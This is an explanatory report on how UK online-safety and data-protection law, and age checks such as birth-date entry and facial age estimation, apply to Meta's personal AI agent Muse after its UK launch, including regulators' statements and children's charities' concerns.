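Jolly, the furry mascot, is relevant to design, as is the toy-like look of the Muse Charm if the device reaches the UK. Meta could answer that the character is decoration on software for managing inboxes and bookings. That argument has some merit because the test concerns the service as a whole, and a mascot would not make a tax-return website attractive to many 12-year-olds.

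The mascot counts for more with Muse because children also have reasons to use the software, such as free help with homework.

The result also depends on what kind of service Muse is. Ofcom's finding that eight in ten UK children use chatbots is strong evidence against Meta if Muse is a kind of chatbot, but matters much less if it is a kind of office software. Ofcom also reported that both children and adults use chatbots for companionship, which a character with a name and a voice could easily offer. Meta calls Muse an agent, but people use it by chatting to it, so the comparison with chatbots seems fairer.

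Meta would therefore find it hard to justify concluding that children are unlikely to use Muse, unless it has an effective age check or good evidence about its users.

WhatsApp admits 13-year-olds, so children clearly use the service. The duties to protect children cover only the parts of the service that children can access, and Meta may exclude a part only if age verification or age estimation normally keeps children out of it.

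### What follows in each case

| Muse's position | Online Safety Act | Children's Code |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, and age checks normally keep children out | Illegal-content duties only | Does not apply if the checks work |
| Covered, and children are likely to use it | Illegal-content duties and children's duties | Applies |
| Not covered | No duties unless ministers extend the Act | Applies if children are likely to use Muse |

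If Muse is a search service that children are likely to use, Meta could comply without a highly effective age check by making Muse safer for children. That would be awkward because Meta's own terms limit Muse to adults, and enforcing the age limit properly might be simpler.

On 6 October, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it. Ofcom could ask the same question about adding Muse to WhatsApp, because the Act requires a new risk assessment before a significant change to a service. The current investigation doesn't concern Muse, and opening it doesn't establish that Meta broke the law.

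If the Act does not cover Muse, Ofcom can do little for now. Ministers have a new power to extend the Act, and Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* notes that this power applies to any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content. Muse would qualify. Ministers could use the power against illegal AI-generated content and against the use of AI to commit or assist the Act's priority offences. The second use may matter more for an agent, which could send a fraudulent message as well as write one. Neither use would require Meta to check that users are adults.

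Data protection law applies in all three cases. Under the Children's Code, a service should be more certain of its users' ages when its use of their data is riskier. Meta would therefore probably struggle to persuade the ICO that asking users to type in their date of birth was enough for an agent that may read a whole inbox.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 strengthened the ICO's position by amending the UK GDPR. Unlike the code, the amended UK GDPR legally requires companies to take account of the extra protection children need when designing online services that children are likely to use.

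### How many children appear to be adults

If Muse takes a user's age from an existing Meta account, the most useful UK evidence is Ofcom's research on the ages attached to children's social media profiles. A survey Ofcom published in 2022 found that 32% of about 1,000 children aged 8 to 17 with their own profiles had one with an age of 18 or over, as did 23% of those aged 8 to 12. When Ofcom repeated the research in 2024, the overall figure had fallen to 22%.

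Many of these children probably claimed to be 13 so they could join a social network when they were too young, and did not intend to pass as adults.

Based on Ofcom's 2024 figure, a check that only read the birthday on a profile would wrongly accept about one child in five. The rate for Muse could be higher or lower. Ofcom asked about several companies' platforms, and Meta has since moved many suspected teenagers into Teen Accounts, which would help only if Muse used those settings. Teenagers who want an adults-only product may also be more likely than others to have given a false age, and those with an honest profile could open a new account with a false one.

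The surveys rely on children's own answers, and some children may have forgotten which birth date they used. But the surveys include children Meta has not found, unlike Meta's count of the accounts it has moved.

### How accurate face estimates are near 18

Facial age estimation would not rely on a previously entered birthday. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published independent tests of six programs in 2024, using about 11.5 million photographs from US government records such as visa applications and border crossings. On visa photographs, the best program was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best program in a 2014 test. Errors were almost always larger for female faces.

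More recent software is more accurate. Yoti, whose face check Meta uses on Instagram, reports an average error of just over a year for 13- to 17-year-olds. That figure comes from the company's own tests, so it is weaker evidence than NIST's.

In 2025, a trial commissioned by the Australian government found that age estimates from faces were least reliable for people within two or three years of the age limit. This makes 16- and 17-year-olds harder than younger children to keep out of any service with a limit of 18, and they are probably the under-18s with the most use for an agent that can book trains.

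#### A worked example

A company can't work out from the average error alone how many 17-year-olds will get in. Suppose a program's age estimates are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve and about two-thirds of estimates within two years of the person's true age. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 people of each age under three possible thresholds.

| True age and result | Must look 18 | Must look 21 | Must look 25 |
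|---|---|---|---|
| 16, wrongly let in | 159 | 6 | 0 |
| 17, wrongly let in | 309 | 23 | 0 |
| 19, wrongly stopped | 309 | 841 | 999 |
| 22, wrongly stopped | 23 | 309 | 933 |
| 30, wrongly stopped | 0 | 0 | 6 |

If the threshold is 18, a 17-year-old passes when the program overestimates their age by at least a year, which happens to nearly a third of 17-year-olds. If the threshold is 21, the error must be at least four years, and only 23 of them pass. But most 19-year-olds would then need another proof of age.

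British shops accept the same trade-off when they sell alcohol. Under the Challenge 25 policy, staff ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification, although the legal age is 18. A wrongly challenged 22-year-old loses a minute or so if they have a driving licence with them. An app can do the same, but the customer has to send a picture of the licence to the company or to a firm that checks ages for it.

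Real results would be less regular, because a program may consistently overestimate the age of one group, and the 17-year-olds who try to pass are more likely to be those who look older. Some will also try again in different light or with make-up.

Meta could reasonably set a high threshold for Muse, because an adult about to give an agent access to their email has less reason than most people to object to a selfie, though some would. These results apply to Muse only if it uses a face check, and it is not publicly known whether it does.

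### What has happened in the UK since July 2025

The Act's child-protection duties took effect in July 2025. On 3 November 2026, Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, told witnesses that a recent Ofcom report had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties began. Her remarks appear in the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript that members and witnesses had not had the chance to correct.

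The finding doesn't show that age checks fail, because a child may have come across the material on a service that didn't have to use a strong check, or on one that knew the child's age and recommended the material anyway. It is also weak evidence of how many 16-year-olds would get past a check on Muse.

People can also avoid UK checks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their device appear to be in another country. Ofcom's *Online Nation 2025* put daily use of VPN apps at about 650,000 people before the duties began, more than 1.4 million in mid-August and around 900,000 in November. Many of these users were probably adults who didn't want to show identification to watch pornography.

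A VPN would be less useful for getting into Muse, because the minimum age in the US is also 18. A VPN would still help if Meta checked ages more strictly in the UK than elsewhere.

Even where the law clearly requires strong age checks, compliance can remain in doubt for a long time. In September 2026, 14 months after the duties began, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, had met its duty to keep children away from pornography. No one has established that Meta has a comparable duty to keep children out of Muse.

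Internet Matters' result on false birth dates is the UK finding most likely to apply to Muse, because Muse has the same weakness if it relies on a date of birth. No one has published a test of Muse's own age check, so how often it lets children in is unknown.

### What the regulators said about Muse

UK regulators had prepared for personal AI agents before Muse arrived. The CMA, the ICO, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October they issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to such agents. On 16 November the DRCF wrote to ministers, including the chancellor and the culture secretary, setting out what the regulators expected of companies launching these products (DRCF, 2026).

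Ofcom took part in both. But the statements accompanying the launch, as described in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026), came from the other three regulators.

#### The ICO

Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, said Meta had committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The ICO said the scheme would let it scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. It did not say how often Meta would report or what figures Meta would provide.

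The scheme could produce useful evidence about age, such as how many accounts Meta has closed because it suspected the user was under 18. Nothing in the ICO's statement indicates that Meta has agreed to report this, but the ICO can legally demand information, so it doesn't depend entirely on Meta's cooperation.

Arnold said Meta was responsible for making sure its products fully complied with data protection law. The statement did not approve Muse. The ICO's concern for the "wider public" as well as users would naturally cover children whose details are in a parent's inbox.

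#### The CMA and Meta's terms

The CMA (2026) said that it had talked to Meta for several weeks, after Meta told it about the planned UK launch. They discussed whether Meta's terms reflected consumers' statutory rights and whether the way Meta offered Muse complied with consumer law. Meta then changed the terms, and the discussions continue.

Politico's comparison of the UK and US terms, published the same day, doesn't show which of the differences resulted from those talks.

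Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said the regulator now needed to examine how Muse worked in practice, according to Faisal. The CMA wants companies to explain an agent's risks when people sign up and to tell users what each level of access would let the agent do. It also wants terms that don't surprise customers about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

None of this appears to have been about age. Neither the ICO's statement nor the CMA's account of its talks with Meta mentions a minimum age or an age check.

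One of the CMA's principles could still apply. Under that principle, the way a company presents an agent should be consistent with how the agent operates. If Meta tells the public that Muse is for adults but lets in anyone who enters an adult's date of birth, a parent might argue that the label is misleading. The CMA has not made that argument, and Meta could reply that it promised only a rule about who may use Muse.

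The regulators also invited people to report their experiences of Muse and other agents through an online form. The CMA listed consumer protection, privacy and payments as the subjects of interest, but not underage use. A parent whose 15-year-old had ordered trainers through Muse could still report a payment problem.

#### The FCA and the UK version of Muse

The FCA warned technology companies that it would regulate their agents as financial services if the agents began to resemble financial advice or payment services. The UK version of Muse has more limited financial features than the American one. Faisal reports that it initially cannot read bank statements or see a user's balances, investments or mortgage details. Meta said it would connect Muse to UK banking services only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needed.

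This reduces what a teenager could expose by connecting their own or a parent's bank account. It makes less difference to shopping, because Muse can still pay through a digital wallet.

### Reactions from UK children's groups

No UK children's charity is known to have responded publicly to Muse's age limit in the two weeks after the launch. The closest statement is Internet Matters' *Joint letter on children's media literacy* (2026), a response to the planned social media ban for under-16s. Internet Matters and other groups, including the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, sent it to the prime minister on 6 October, seven weeks before Muse reached the UK.

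The groups argued that a ban alone would not protect children, partly because children also use AI tools and often adopt new technology long before regulators can respond. They warned that children who get round a restriction may be less willing to tell anyone what they encounter, for fear of getting into trouble. That concern applies at least as much to Muse as to social media. A 15-year-old who has secretly used an agent to buy something has a reason to hide a mistake, and a parent may find out too late to cancel the order.

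The letter also described a "dangerous cliff edge" at 16, when teenagers suddenly gain access to platforms they are unprepared for. An enforced limit on Muse would create a similar change at 18, when someone who had never used an agent could give one access to their email and a way to pay.

The groups proposed better teaching about technology at school and more practical help for parents. They did not offer this as a substitute for regulation, and said responsibility for online safety should not shift onto children and families.
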